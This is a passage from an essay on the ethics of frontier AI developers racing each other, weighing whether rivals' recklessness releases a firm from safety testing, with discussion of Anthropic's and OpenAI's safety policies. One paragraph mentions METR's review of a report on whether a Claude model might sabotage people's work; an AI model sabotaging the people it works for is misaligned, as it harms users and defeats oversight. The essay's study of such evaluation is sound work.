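Visibility can also make it less risky to hold back first. In the table with the assurance problem, suppose one developer chooses first and its rival sees the choice. If the developer races, the rival will race too, and each gets 2. If the developer holds back, a rival with the payoffs in that table will also hold back, because 4 is better than 3. A sceptical rival, for whom racing alone is worth more than 4, will race and leave the developer with nothing. Holding back is therefore worthwhile if the developer thinks there is more than a one-half chance that the rival will follow. When neither can see the other's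 choice, that chance must be more than two thirds.

The second premise may be false for a particular rival. In Roussel and colleagues' subversion case, the weaker side races partly because the leader has paused, so announcing a pause could encourage the rival to race. A developer can limit this danger by holding back in stages. It might delay a release by two weeks, show that it has done so, and see whether its rival delays too before deciding whether to wait another two. This risks much less ground than announcing a year's pause without knowing whether the rival will follow.

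The third premise depends on what the developer has to reveal. Katzke and Futerman describe a similar difficulty in arms control, drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Inspectors need to see enough to confirm that a country is keeping an agreement, but what they see may also help its enemies. A developer that opened its laboratories to rivals would give away methods worth billions of dollars and might help a less careful company catch up.

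### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator can confirm a developer's restraint without revealing its methods to a rival. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes that frontier developers give evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to doing so whether or not others followed. The evaluators would check that the company followed its safety practices and kept its commitments, and would report incidents. They would also help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

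Such evaluators could check what a rival cannot verify from outside, including whether the company had run the tests it promised, how quickly it was training new models, and whether it already had a much more capable model that it had not announced. Fudenberg and Koh note that these checks would shorten or remove the delay before rivals learned of a secret race. The evaluator only has to report whether the company has kept to the limit, so the company's training method can stay private.

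Evaluators will find it much harder to confirm that a model is safe than to confirm that a developer ran a particular test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage people's work. METR (2026) found that the report generally presented the evidence clearly, but disagreed with the strength of its reasoning in several places. Two well-informed groups can look at the same evidence and still disagree about how much it proves. A rival can get a clear answer about whether a developer ran a test for three months, but may not get one about whether three months was enough.

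An evaluator may also depend on the company for information. Anthropic gave METR five passages missing from the public version of its report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). A rival would normally see far less, but a company could still leave out something important that reviewers would not know to ask for. An evaluator who works alongside the staff is more likely to notice such an omission, but might still not learn of a project in another building.

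The evaluator must also be free to report bad news. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of several companies, in which METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons of their capability or safety. METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public. A reader commented below the report that, according to one of its footnotes, companies could leave the process at any time without the public finding out.

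These conditions may have been reasonable for a pilot, since companies might otherwise have refused to take part, but they are much less suitable for an assurance problem. If a company can leave in secret, its rivals learn nothing from the absence of bad news, because the evaluator might have found no problem or might have lost access. A bank supervisor is in a stronger position because the bank cannot ask it to leave. Voluntary evaluators could partly make up for this weakness if they and the company agreed in advance to announce any loss of access within a few days. Such an announcement would give rivals the new sign that Hobbes thought necessary before anyone could fairly abandon an agreement.

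One company's evaluators also give assurance in only one direction. Anthropic's evaluators can show OpenAI what Anthropic is doing, but they cannot tell Anthropic whether OpenAI is doing the same. If OpenAI let evaluators in and they reported that it had dropped its tests, Anthropic would know that it was holding back alone, but it would still have to decide what it owed the public.

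## Whether a firm's duty of restraint lapses when rivals ignore it

A developer that learns its rivals have dropped their safety tests might conclude that it no longer has to run its own. Its argument would have three premises:

1. A developer's duty to hold back comes from a rule that would benefit everyone if all developers kept it.
2. Such a rule binds a developer only while enough of the others keep it.
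3. The others are not keeping it.

Therefore, the developer is free to race. If the duty has lapsed, the developer does nothing wrong by racing. This is a stronger claim than that racing is tempting or that most people would do the same.

### Keeping the rules alone

The idea that a duty of restraint lapses when others ignore it goes back at least to Hobbes. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, he argues that people should always want to keep the rules that make peace possible, but need not act on them where nobody else does. Someone who kept every promise in such a place would become "prey to others" and bring about his own "certain ruin". In chapter 14, he holds that nobody has to give up a right that other people refuse to give up.

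A firm facing certain ruin stands to lose much more than one facing a bad year. In *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature*, Silver and Garofalo interpret Hobbes as excusing people who break the rules only if they have no assurance that others will follow them and must break them to protect a vital interest. Vital interests include survival and whatever makes a life worth living, but not the wish to avoid being the only one who complies.

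Silver and Garofalo also point out that Hobbes's state of nature is a relation between particular parties who have no common authority to protect them from each other. Soldiers in a civil war are in a state of nature with the enemy but not with their own side. Many companies, they argue, are in a state of nature with their rivals, because governments protect companies from fraud but deliberately not from ruin by competition. Even if that is right, a developer is not in a state of nature with a nurse in another city. She isn't trying to put it out of business, and the same courts protect them both. Hobbes's reasoning might permit the developer to break its promises to a rival it cannot trust, but it does not permit the developer to endanger the nurse.

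The principle of fair play, which H. L. A. Hart and Rawls developed, better supports the second premise. Under this principle, people who benefit from a cooperative scheme should do their part in it. A subway needs most riders to pay, so someone who jumps the turnstile takes advantage of those who do. The principle's implications are less clear when half the riders jump the turnstile. Hughes explains in *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure* that an honest person then has to choose between contributing to unfairness and becoming a victim of it, and theories of fair play do not easily settle which is worse.

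Hughes thinks a business may sometimes ignore a rule that its rivals ignore. In his example, a city limits parking on busy streets to one hour. One moving company ignores the limit, so its trucks deliver faster and more cheaply. Its competitors cannot match its prices while obeying. Hughes concludes that they may ignore the limit too, because the rule is useful but a city could reasonably do without it, and a moving company doesn't need parking to be as fair and efficient as possible.

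He reaches the opposite conclusion about safety regulations, which companies must follow even under competitive pressure because everyone needs to know what precautions to expect from other people. He makes a similar argument about property. Every business relies on other people, including those who feel unfairly treated, to leave its goods alone, so a shop that evades taxes because its rivals do could hardly complain if customers stole from it on the same principle.

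Hughes is writing about laws, and no law requires the developer to spend three more months on tests. The developer therefore has more room to decide how much testing is enough, and it might reasonably settle on ten weeks. But a rival's decision to stop testing is no evidence of whether the developer's own model is safe.

The third premise also needs evidence. OpenAI had strong rivals when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so a developer cannot assume that its rivals have abandoned restraint.

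### Green's five conditions

The ethicist Ronald Green looked for a position between always following the crowd and never doing so. In *When is "Everyone's Doing It" A Moral Justification?* (1991), he proposes five conditions for when widespread bad behaviour can justify joining in. In outline, they are:

1. Refusing to join in would cause serious and unavoidable harm to oneself.
2. Joining in would not harm others out of proportion to the harm it avoids.
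3. Joining in would not encourage others to behave in the same way or worse.
4. Refusing would not lead others to stop.
5. Refusing would unavoidably cause greater harm to other people.

Green does not treat every condition as sufficient by itself. The fifth, for example, has to be considered together with the third and fourth.

Suppose a developer cuts its testing from three months to two weeks because its rivals have done so. To meet the first condition, it would have to show that it had no better way to avoid serious harm. Green counts going out of business as unavoidable harm if every alternative would lead to it, but he requires a reasonable and impartial comparison of the alternatives. A developer that could raise more money, or keep selling its previous model while it finished testing, would fail this condition.

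The second condition is harder to meet, because the developer would be risking other people's lives to avoid losing money. Green notes that the philosopher Marcus Singer used a similar consideration to limit physical violence when no one's life is threatened. That describes the situation of a company in financial trouble, even severe trouble.

The third condition concerns the example the developer sets. If one developer cuts its tests, others could follow, much as unsafe moves seemed to prompt more unsafe moves in Domingos and Han's experiment. Green also considers what would happen if everyone knew the behaviour was permissible. If each developer could drop its tests as soon as a rival had, a false rumour might be enough to end testing everywhere.

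Whether the developer meets the fourth condition depends on its rivals, since some of them might hold back if they were confident that the developer would too. Green cites the philosopher Kurt Baier, who argued that if people cannot avert the bad consequences, "there is no reason why I should make a sacrifice". This reasoning applies only when the harm cannot get any worse. If nine factories have already poisoned a river and filtering a tenth factory's waste would not save any fish, its owner can reasonably spend the money elsewhere. But a second untested model might cause a disaster that the first would not have.

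The fifth condition would require the developer to show that stopping would make things worse for other people, for example because a more dangerous company would take its customers. A rival's decision to skip tests does not establish this, so the developer would need other evidence.

The business ethicist Richard De George objected to the whole approach in *Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991), arguing that "everyone's doing it" does not usually morally justify an otherwise immoral act. Children try this excuse on their parents without success, and business people use it when they pay bribes abroad. When Abraham pleaded with God to spare Sodom, he asked whether ten just men lived there and did not argue that anyone was just for doing what everyone else did.

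Green (1991) replies in *Everyone's Doing It* by referring to his interpretation of Kant, in which testing a moral principle resembles making a law. This fits the role of public rules in his conditions. On this approach, the developer has to ask whether it could publicly allow every company in its position to cut tests, and counting how many already cut them would not answer that question.

De George is right that a practice is not justified just because many firms follow it. If avoiding bankruptcy were a good enough reason to skip a test, it would also justify the first company to skip one. But other people's behaviour can change the effect of an act. Hughes describes Italian companies in the 1970s whose tax authorities expected them to underreport their profits by 30 to 70 percent. The authorities answered each return with a bill for several times the amount it showed. The return had become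 an opening offer in a negotiation, so a company that reported a low figure was not deceiving anyone.

Hughes adds that a practice replaces a law only if the community at large accepts it, not just the companies that benefit. So if every frontier developer shortened its tests, that would not create a new standard of care unless the public also thought the shorter tests were enough. Even then, public acceptance would not make a dangerous model safer, whereas common practice did make a low figure on an Italian tax return less misleading.

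### Duties to rivals and duties to everyone else

Two trucking companies use the same roads. One stops inspecting its brakes, saves $4,000 a truck each year and passes the whole saving on to its customers. The other makes $3,000 a truck in profit. If it matches the new price and keeps inspecting its brakes, it will lose $1,000 a truck.

If a trucking company wins customers by cheating on brake inspections, its rival has a legitimate complaint against it. But the rival still owes working brakes to other people on the road, who have done nothing to release it from that duty. A pedestrian injured by one of the rival's trucks does not lose her claim to safe trucks because another company stopped inspecting its own.

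The main objection to the argument for lapse is that a developer owes the endangered public a duty not to expose them to unacceptable risk, so its rivals have no power to release it from that duty. Debts work in the same way. If two people each borrow $100 from a neighbour and one refuses to repay, the other still owes $100 unless the neighbour cancels the debt.

A defender of the argument could reply that each company owes the public safe brakes only if the others provide them too. It is hard to see why the public would accept this condition. Suppose each fleet causes one serious crash a year with inspections and three without. When the first company stops inspecting, the yearly total rises from two to four. If the second company also stops, it rises to six. The pedestrian therefore has as much reason as before to want the second company's brakes to work. If customers move to the first company,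 some of the crashes that the second company's inspections would prevent will happen anyway. This is a reason to doubt how much good the inspections do, but it doesn't show that the second company no longer owes them to anybody.

The argument that the duty lapses is more convincing in sport. A professional cyclist who takes drugs mainly wrongs the other riders, who are entitled to a fair race. If they are all taking the same drugs, they can hardly complain when one more rider does too. The cyclist may still wrong any remaining clean riders, and spectators who believe the race is honest. But if every rider took drugs and every spectator knew, it would be hard to name anyone the cyclist had treated unfairly. A trucking company that stops inspecting its brakes, by contrast, endangers other people on the road, however many of its rivals do the same.

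Companies owe their rivals much less than cyclists owe theirs. In *Competition Wrongs*, Nicolas Cornell notes that a company does not have to answer to its rivals for ruining them by selling something better or cheaper. A developer therefore has few duties to its rivals that their misconduct could release it from.

Hughes describes a case that involves both kinds of duty. A rancher in a community where officials rarely enforce the law saves money by letting his cattle graze on his neighbours' land. If the neighbours are also ranchers, Hughes thinks they might be justified in grazing their cattle on his land in return. But other ranchers who compete with him may not protect their sales by using the land of innocent third parties, because his conduct affects only what people may do to him.

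Suppose two developers agree that neither will release a new model before June, and one breaks the agreement in April. The other no longer has to wait until June for its rival's sake. It may release its model at once if the model passed every necessary test in March, but it still has to wait if the tests are unfinished, because the agreement was never its only reason for running them. The first premise of the argument for lapse therefore holds for the June date, which existed only because the companies agreed on it, but not for the duty to avoid endangering strangers.

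### Taking up the slack

In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Liam Murphy discusses a related question about duties to help. He argues that helping people in need is a shared project, and that nobody should have to sacrifice more because others don't do their part. Suppose ten people could feed a village by giving $100 each, and nine of them give nothing. On Murphy's view, the tenth need not make up the missing $900.

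Murphy's principle allows other people's failures to limit what someone owes, but the tenth person still owes $100, so the principle does not support the argument for lapse. If a trucking company's share of road safety is to maintain its own brakes, the principle gives it no reason to stop.

The principle is also a rather poor fit for duties not to harm. People can divide up a collection for a hungry village in several reasonable ways, so it makes sense to ask what each should contribute. The duty not to poison the village's well doesn't need dividing, because each person can fulfill it completely and one person's failure does not increase the burden on anyone else.

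Even for duties to help, Murphy's conclusion can be hard to accept. Suppose two children are drowning and two adults are nearby. One adult walks away. The other pulls out one child and could easily go back for the second. It would be shocking if she went home because she had done her half.

David Miller and Anja Karnein disagree about what the rescuer owes the child after the other adult walks away. In *Taking Up the Slack?* (2011), Miller argues that justice requires people to do only their fair share, although they may have humanitarian reasons to do more. Karnein replies in *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014) that there is a duty to take up the slack. She argues that the adult who walked away has treated the rescuer unfairly, but that the two adults should settle this between themselves and the child should not suffer for it. The rescuer can demand something from the other adult afterwards.

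Karnein seems right about the pond, where the second rescue requires little sacrifice and the child would otherwise die. Miller's position is more attractive when there is no end to other people's failures. Someone who had to make up for every donation that others failed to make would have no money or time left for anything else.

The disagreement matters for AI when a developer could protect people from a rival's model, for example by sharing a tool it has built that detects cyberattacks by the rival's untested system. Karnein's view implies that the developer may have to share the tool, at least if doing so would burden it little, while Miller's implies that sharing would be good but not required as a matter of justice. Testing its own model is different, because that task did not arise from anyone else's failure.

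A rival's recklessness could also leave less room for further risk. Suppose the public could reasonably accept a total risk of 2 in 10,000 a year from two developers, or 1 in 10,000 from each. If one developer takes a risk of 5 in 10,000, Karnein's reasoning suggests that the other should perhaps reduce its own risk below 1 in 10,000, if the burden of doing so is reasonable. Murphy and Miller's reasoning suggests that it may stay at 1 in 10,000. Neither argument gives it a reason to exceed that level.

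### The second-best objection

Another argument that the duty lapses is based on efficiency, Heath's reason for forbidding companies to exploit market failures. If rivals are already exploiting them, one company's restraint may not make the market any more efficient.

This argument relies on the theory of the second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out in 1956. They showed that when a market violates one condition of efficiency, meeting all the others may not be best and can even make the outcome worse, because two failures sometimes offset each other.

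For example, suppose a chemical costs $4 a litre to make and its production does $6 of damage to the neighbours' health, so each litre costs society $10. A monopolist charges $10, so customers buy the chemical only when it is worth at least $10 to them, which happens to be the efficient result. If a regulator breaks up the monopoly and competition lowers the price to $4, people will buy litres that are worth $5 to them and cost society $10. The regulator has corrected one market failure but made the economy less efficient, because the high price was limiting the pollution.

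Steinberg (2017) argues in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World* that Heath's approach cannot provide any substantive ethical guidelines for real companies. Steinberg reasons that the conditions of perfect competition do not hold in reality, and that in an imperfect market, meeting as many of the remaining conditions as possible is not the way to get the most efficient result.

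Heath's partial answer, according to Endörfer and Larue, is to treat his rules as rough guides and look at the gains from each exchange instead of the efficiency of the whole economy. He argues that every voluntary exchange makes both the buyer and the seller better off. Endörfer and Larue reply that a monopolist's overpriced sales do that too, so this standard is much weaker than the one Heath began with. Applying the standard to AI also takes some care, because a sale can benefit a developer and its customer while endangering a third party.

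A better reply is that the theory of the second best shows only that meeting one more condition *may* fail to help. The monopoly case works because one failure, the high price, holds back the other, the pollution. A developer that appeals to the theory should therefore have to identify the failure that skipping tests would offset.

Companies often receive only part of the benefit of their research, so they may do too little of it. The extra reward for rushing could make up for this. That could be a good argument for racing to develop an ordinary product, but when a product might cause a catastrophe, the benefit of faster research has to be compared with a much larger possible loss.

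A rival's early release can make a developer's own early release harder to justify. In the earlier example, an early release gave customers $20 billion in benefits and added $50 billion in expected losses from disaster, a net cost of $30 billion. If a rival has already released a similar model, customers gain less from a second one, perhaps $5 billion. But if the second model could cause a disaster in some way that the first could not, it still adds almost the full $50 billion in expected losses, and the net cost rises to about $45 billion.

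The dangers might overlap, though, because a criminal who can already get help with a biological weapon from one model may gain little from a second. If the rival's model already creates 80 percent of the danger, the developer's release adds an expected loss of $10 billion, which is still more than the $5 billion benefit. If the overlap is more than 90 percent, society gains on balance from the release.

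The reply to Steinberg is strong but not decisive for catastrophic risk. A rival's release could in principle make a second release less harmful. But a developer would need good evidence that its model adds almost no new danger, and the tests it wants to skip are one of the main ways to get that evidence. There are also reasons for restraint besides efficiency. For example, Endörfer and Larue's rule against foreseeable severe harm applies whether or not the rest of the market is efficient.

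### Excuses, lost profit and ruin

A developer might accept that skipping tests is wrong but ask not to be blamed. That would be an excuse rather than a justification. A surgeon who cuts a patient open to remove a tumour has a justification, because the operation isn't wrong. In an example from Silver and Garofalo, Jill sweetens Mary's tea from a bag labelled as sugar that actually contains poison. Jill has an excuse, because poisoning Mary is wrong but Jill had no way of knowing.

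When businesspeople say competition forced their hand, they often leave it unclear whether they mean this as a justification or an excuse. Silver and Garofalo quote Dermot Gleeson, a former chairman of Allied Irish Bank, who told the Irish parliament that if the bank had stopped lending before the 2008 financial crisis, competitors would have taken its customers within a week. If this was a justification, the bank could do the same in the next property boom, but if it was only an excuse, the bank should try to make sure that it never has to do so again.

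Green allows that competitive pressure can be a justification, while Heath treats it as an excuse at most. Endörfer and Larue quote Heath's view that other people's failure to meet their obligations "does not undo the obligation for everyone else". But he accepts that a company that was alone in following all his rules would soon disappear from the market. Heath's 2018 paper *But Everyone Else is Doing It* discusses American paper companies that, to avoid bankruptcy, exploited a loophole by burning more fossil fuel, even though this clearly damaged the environment. Silver and Garofalo report that he thinks companies can claim an excuse only if they have lobbied for rules that would have prevented the wrongdoing.

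Kavka, in *When Two 'Wrongs' Make a Right*, is somewhat more permissive. He argues that competitors' violations can make a company's own violations permissible if it would otherwise suffer an unfair disadvantage, but only under quite restricted conditions. One is that the company must act to avoid losing ground to companies that break the rules, not to gain ground on companies that keep them.

Heath objects that this distinction between defensive and offensive conduct depends on people's state of mind. Competitors usually see their own conduct as defensive and everyone else's as offensive, so they all feel entitled to break the rules. If two developers each heard that the other was about to shorten its tests, both could shorten their own in self-defence, although neither had planned to.

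Silver and Garofalo try to make the test more objective by basing it on competitive disadvantage, which business scholars have studied at length. In their view, a company may have an excuse for breaking a moral rule if doing so was necessary to avoid a substantial net disadvantage and reasonable managers could not have found a more ethical way to avoid it. They add that a company with an excuse can still face legal punishment and have to compensate its victims.

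This standard is too generous for a race. Silver and Garofalo accept that a company may have an excuse for being the first to adopt an unethical strategy when being first brings a large enough advantage. Every frontier developer could therefore claim the excuse before any rival had skipped a test. A company can also fall behind without being ruined, since it can lose its lead for a year and still have billions of dollars in revenue. People also tend to overestimate how much they will lose by coming second, as Hill and Stein found among scientists.

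Even when a company faces ruin, the people who work there usually do not. Silver and Garofalo argue that employees and managers in countries with reasonable public support can lose their jobs without losing their vital interests. The excuse would therefore have to belong to the company itself, which requires the controversial assumption that a company's survival matters morally apart from the interests of its staff and shareholders. An engineer whose manager says "approve this model or you're fired" may have a different excuse, because the manager has pressured her personally, but that excuse does not cover the manager.

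Hughes allows some people to break the law in order to survive. In his example, domestic workers who can find only untaxed jobs and earn barely enough to eat need not pay income tax if they would die as a result. But he holds that businesspeople must normally let a company fail before they break the laws that define other people's property, and his argument covers safety regulations too. If a company can survive only by exposing strangers to serious danger, its bankruptcy is the smaller loss.

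Rivals' behaviour can still affect how much a company has to spend on safety, because the same precaution may cost more when nobody else takes it. Suppose waiting two weeks for one more outside opinion costs a developer $20 million when its rivals also wait, and $500 million when they do not. If its other tests already show that the risk to the public is acceptably low, the extra opinion may be worth $20 million but not $500 million. The developer could reasonably release its model without that opinion if its rivals are not waiting.

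The trucking company could likewise replace weekly brake inspections with monthly ones after its rival cut prices, if that were enough to keep the brakes reliable. But it could not send out a truck whose brakes it had good reason to distrust, however many customers it was losing. Nor may a developer release a model if its testing leaves the public at unacceptable risk. If it can't afford to make the model safe enough, it should sell a less dangerous one or leave that part of the market to others.

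## The argument that a less careful firm would take its place

A developer that leaves part of the market to others may be leaving it to a company that tests even less. This worry leads to the replacement argument, which holds that a firm may take part in a harmful activity because a less careful firm would otherwise take its place. A developer that argues this way does not claim that its rivals have released it from its duty to the public. It claims that holding back would put the public in more danger. The argument has three premises:

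1. If the developer holds back, a less careful one will take its place.
2. The public will then be in more danger than if the developer had carried on.
3. A developer may do whatever leaves the public in less danger, even if its own model is dangerous.

Therefore, the developer may carry on.

To answer this argument, a critic has to show either that the developer has misjudged the danger or that comparing dangers is not enough to justify its conduct. Reminding the developer of what it owes outsiders doesn't answer the argument, because the developer is appealing to their safety.

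### Scientists who work on weapons

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reasoning in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because someone else would do it anyway. Glover thinks the excuse sometimes has force, since refusing the job saves nobody if an equally able scientist is certain to take it and nothing else changes. But he warns that people who use the excuse often overlook side effects, such as encouraging others by their example.

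Glover is much less sympathetic to people who say that their contribution is too small to matter. In his best-known example, a hundred villagers are about to eat a hundred beans each when a hundred bandits arrive. If each bandit steals one villager's lunch, each does harm. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager could notice what any one bandit took, but the villagers all go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his share. By the same reasoning, a developer cannot dismiss an added risk of 0.1 percentage points as trivial when ten developers are each adding as much. The replacement argument is different because it applies to a bandit who knows that another is waiting to take his place.

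Bernard Williams had already described a harder case in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). George, a chemist with small children and poor health, cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If George refuses, the job will go to a chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research more eagerly. A utilitarian would say that George obviously should accept. Williams doubted that he should accept at all. He thought that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions, and that George would lose his integrity if he had to set aside his deepest convictions whenever other people's plans made that useful.

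Williams thought that consequences sometimes decide such cases. He imagined a traveller who could save nineteen prisoners by shooting a twentieth, and thought that shooting was probably, though not obviously, right.

His objection gives an engineer a good reason to turn down a job at an AI company, even if a less scrupulous engineer would take it. It has less force against the company, whose only convictions are those of the people who run it. George also has a stronger case for taking his job than a frontier developer has for competing. He could make the weapons research less dangerous by doing it slowly, whereas a developer that hopes to displace careless rivals has to keep up with them.

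### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy is the clearest case of a company relying on the replacement argument. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic would pause if the safeguards for the next level of dangerous capability weren't ready in time.

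Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always contained an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how it grew. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. From the second version, in October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the American government to regulate.

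Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, but protection strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its models became a recommendation. The company replaced the old promise with commitments to publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

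Anthropic (2026) explained that three difficulties together had made the old policy unworkable. First, the company's tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial did not settle whether the risk was high. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company might be unable to build some of the later safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND considers the strongest level of security against state hackers currently impossible.

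These difficulties do not by themselves justify carrying on, because a company that can't make a model safe enough could decide not to build it. To justify building it, Anthropic needs the replacement argument, which it gives in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The argument is that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world could become less safe. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

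### When Anthropic says it would still delay

Three of the policy's commitments depend on what rivals do. The first two cover only models that Anthropic calls highly capable. A model reaches that level if it could replace all the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if automated research seems to be doubling the pace of AI progress. The last row of the table describes a situation for which the policy makes no commitment.

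| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All rivals at this level have strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| One rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
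| Rivals are close and some have weak safeguards | Nothing specific |

The replacement argument is about the situation in the table's last row. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the table leaves out. In version 3.1, in April, it stated explicitly that it remains free to do so, though that is not a promise to pause.

Williams and Freund point out that the default has changed too. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if its rivals had none. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals do the same or if it is well ahead. The two rules would give similar results if Anthropic always knew what its rivals were doing. But it admits it often will not know, and in those cases the old rule favoured waiting while the new one allows it to continue.

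Later versions in 2026 changed less. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee Anthropic, request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, from July, specified that AI could be greatly speeding up research without crossing the threshold for automated research, provided other factors kept overall progress steady. It also reduced the number of employees who must receive an unredacted risk report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200. None of these versions restored the promise to pause, and Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026.

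Anthropic has nevertheless held a model back since then. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company postponed a public release in November and limited its employees' use of the model while it improved its safeguards. Amodei said the delay could last longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January. This counts against the view that Anthropic would never slow down alone. But six weeks is probably too short for a less careful company to take its place, so the delay doesn't show what Anthropic would do if holding back meant losing the lead.

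### Criticism and defence of the change

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first. A public promise to pause had made it more embarrassing for Anthropic to release a model without adequate safeguards. If the company had paused, governments would have had a credible sign that the danger was serious. They doubt that anyone will react as strongly to a risk report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and releases the model anyway. They also worry that some of the eleven other companies that have adopted similar policies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

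They became more favourable after comparing Anthropic's options. The company could have kept its promise, paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its model added little risk even when this was untrue. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they prefer to keeping a commitment it would not honour in practice.

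The comparison is a good argument for honesty, but it doesn't show that carrying on is right. A trucking company that admits it will stop inspecting its brakes is more honest than one that pretends to inspect them, but its trucks are no safer.

Some critics feel misled because Anthropic let people believe its promise was firmer than it was. Anyone who joined or supported the company for that reason has a legitimate complaint. Critics also object that a promise hardly counts as one if the company can rewrite it as soon as it becomes hard to keep. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledges that its biggest change was moving away from the implied promise to pause.

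Defenders reply that nobody could have written good rules for such a new danger on the first try. A rigid rule can also make staff spend time on the precautions it names when others would protect people better. And if reaching a threshold would force the company to stop, its managers have a strong incentive to conclude that no model has reached it.

Defenders also doubt that one company's pause would persuade anyone. A company that stopped before it could prove the danger might simply look alarmist, while its rivals found it easier to raise money and hire. A company in the lead is more convincing when it asks everyone to stop, because it would be giving up an advantage. This is a reasonable point about tactics, but it could justify postponing a pause forever, since a company can always say that it will have more influence after one more model.

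Williams and Freund argue that if the problem is that no company can safely slow down alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. They think its efforts fall short of what its own reasoning implies. They also wanted more commitments that would do little harm to its competitive position, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals.

### OpenAI's provision for careless rivals

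In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the exception drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

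OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). But on 1 September, when the company announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the framework's critical level of hacking ability, it still linked to the April 2025 text as the framework it was applying.

OpenAI's exception is narrower than the one in Anthropic's second version because it applies only after a rival has released its system. Anthropic could have acted on a prediction of what a rival would do, so two companies that each expected the other to release a dangerous system could both have lowered their safeguards needlessly.

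The requirement to stay more protective than the rival gives little protection by itself. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards keep the chance of a disaster at 2 percent and a rival releases a system with a 10 percent chance. OpenAI could let its own risk rise to 9 percent and still be more careful than the rival. The requirement not to raise the overall risk gives much more protection, because OpenAI could meet it only if the rival's system had already created nearly all the danger that OpenAI's system would add.

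### When staying in the race lowers the risk

Whether a careful developer makes the public safer by competing depends on four quantities. Suppose the first company to build a very powerful system determines how dangerous the outcome is for everyone. The careful developer has a chance *s* of being first. The risk of disaster is *c* if it is first and *d* if a rival is. By competing, it also makes its rivals hurry, which adds *a* to the risk.

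If the developer stays out, a rival leads and the risk is *d*. If it takes part, the risk is *sc* + (1 − *s*)*d* + *a*. Taking part therefore lowers the risk only if

*s*(*d* − *c*) > *a*.

Suppose the careful developer has a 30 percent chance of leading, and its lead would carry a 6 percent risk while a rival's would carry 10 percent. If its entry did not speed up the race, it would lower the total risk by 0.3 × 4, or 1.2 percentage points. But if its entry does speed up the race and this adds 1.5 points, the total rises from 10 percent to 10.3 percent, and the public would be safer without the careful developer.

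A developer usually has options besides competing as it does now and closing down. The table compares three ways of competing when a rival's lead carries a 10 percent risk. The figures are made up, and the last three columns are in percentage points.

| What the developer does | Chance of leading | Risk if it leads | Gain from its care | Risk from a faster race | Change in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
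| Competes as before | 30% | 6% | 1.2 | 1.5 | +0.3 |
| Cuts tests to go faster | 50% | 9% | 0.5 | 2.0 | +1.5 |
| Tests more and goes slower | 20% | 2% | 1.6 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

Cutting tests makes the developer more likely to win but removes most of the reason for wanting it to win. With other figures, a small cut that greatly improved its chances could lower the total risk. But a developer can't justify skipping three months of tests just by saying that its rivals are worse. It has to show that its better chance of winning would protect people more than the tests would.

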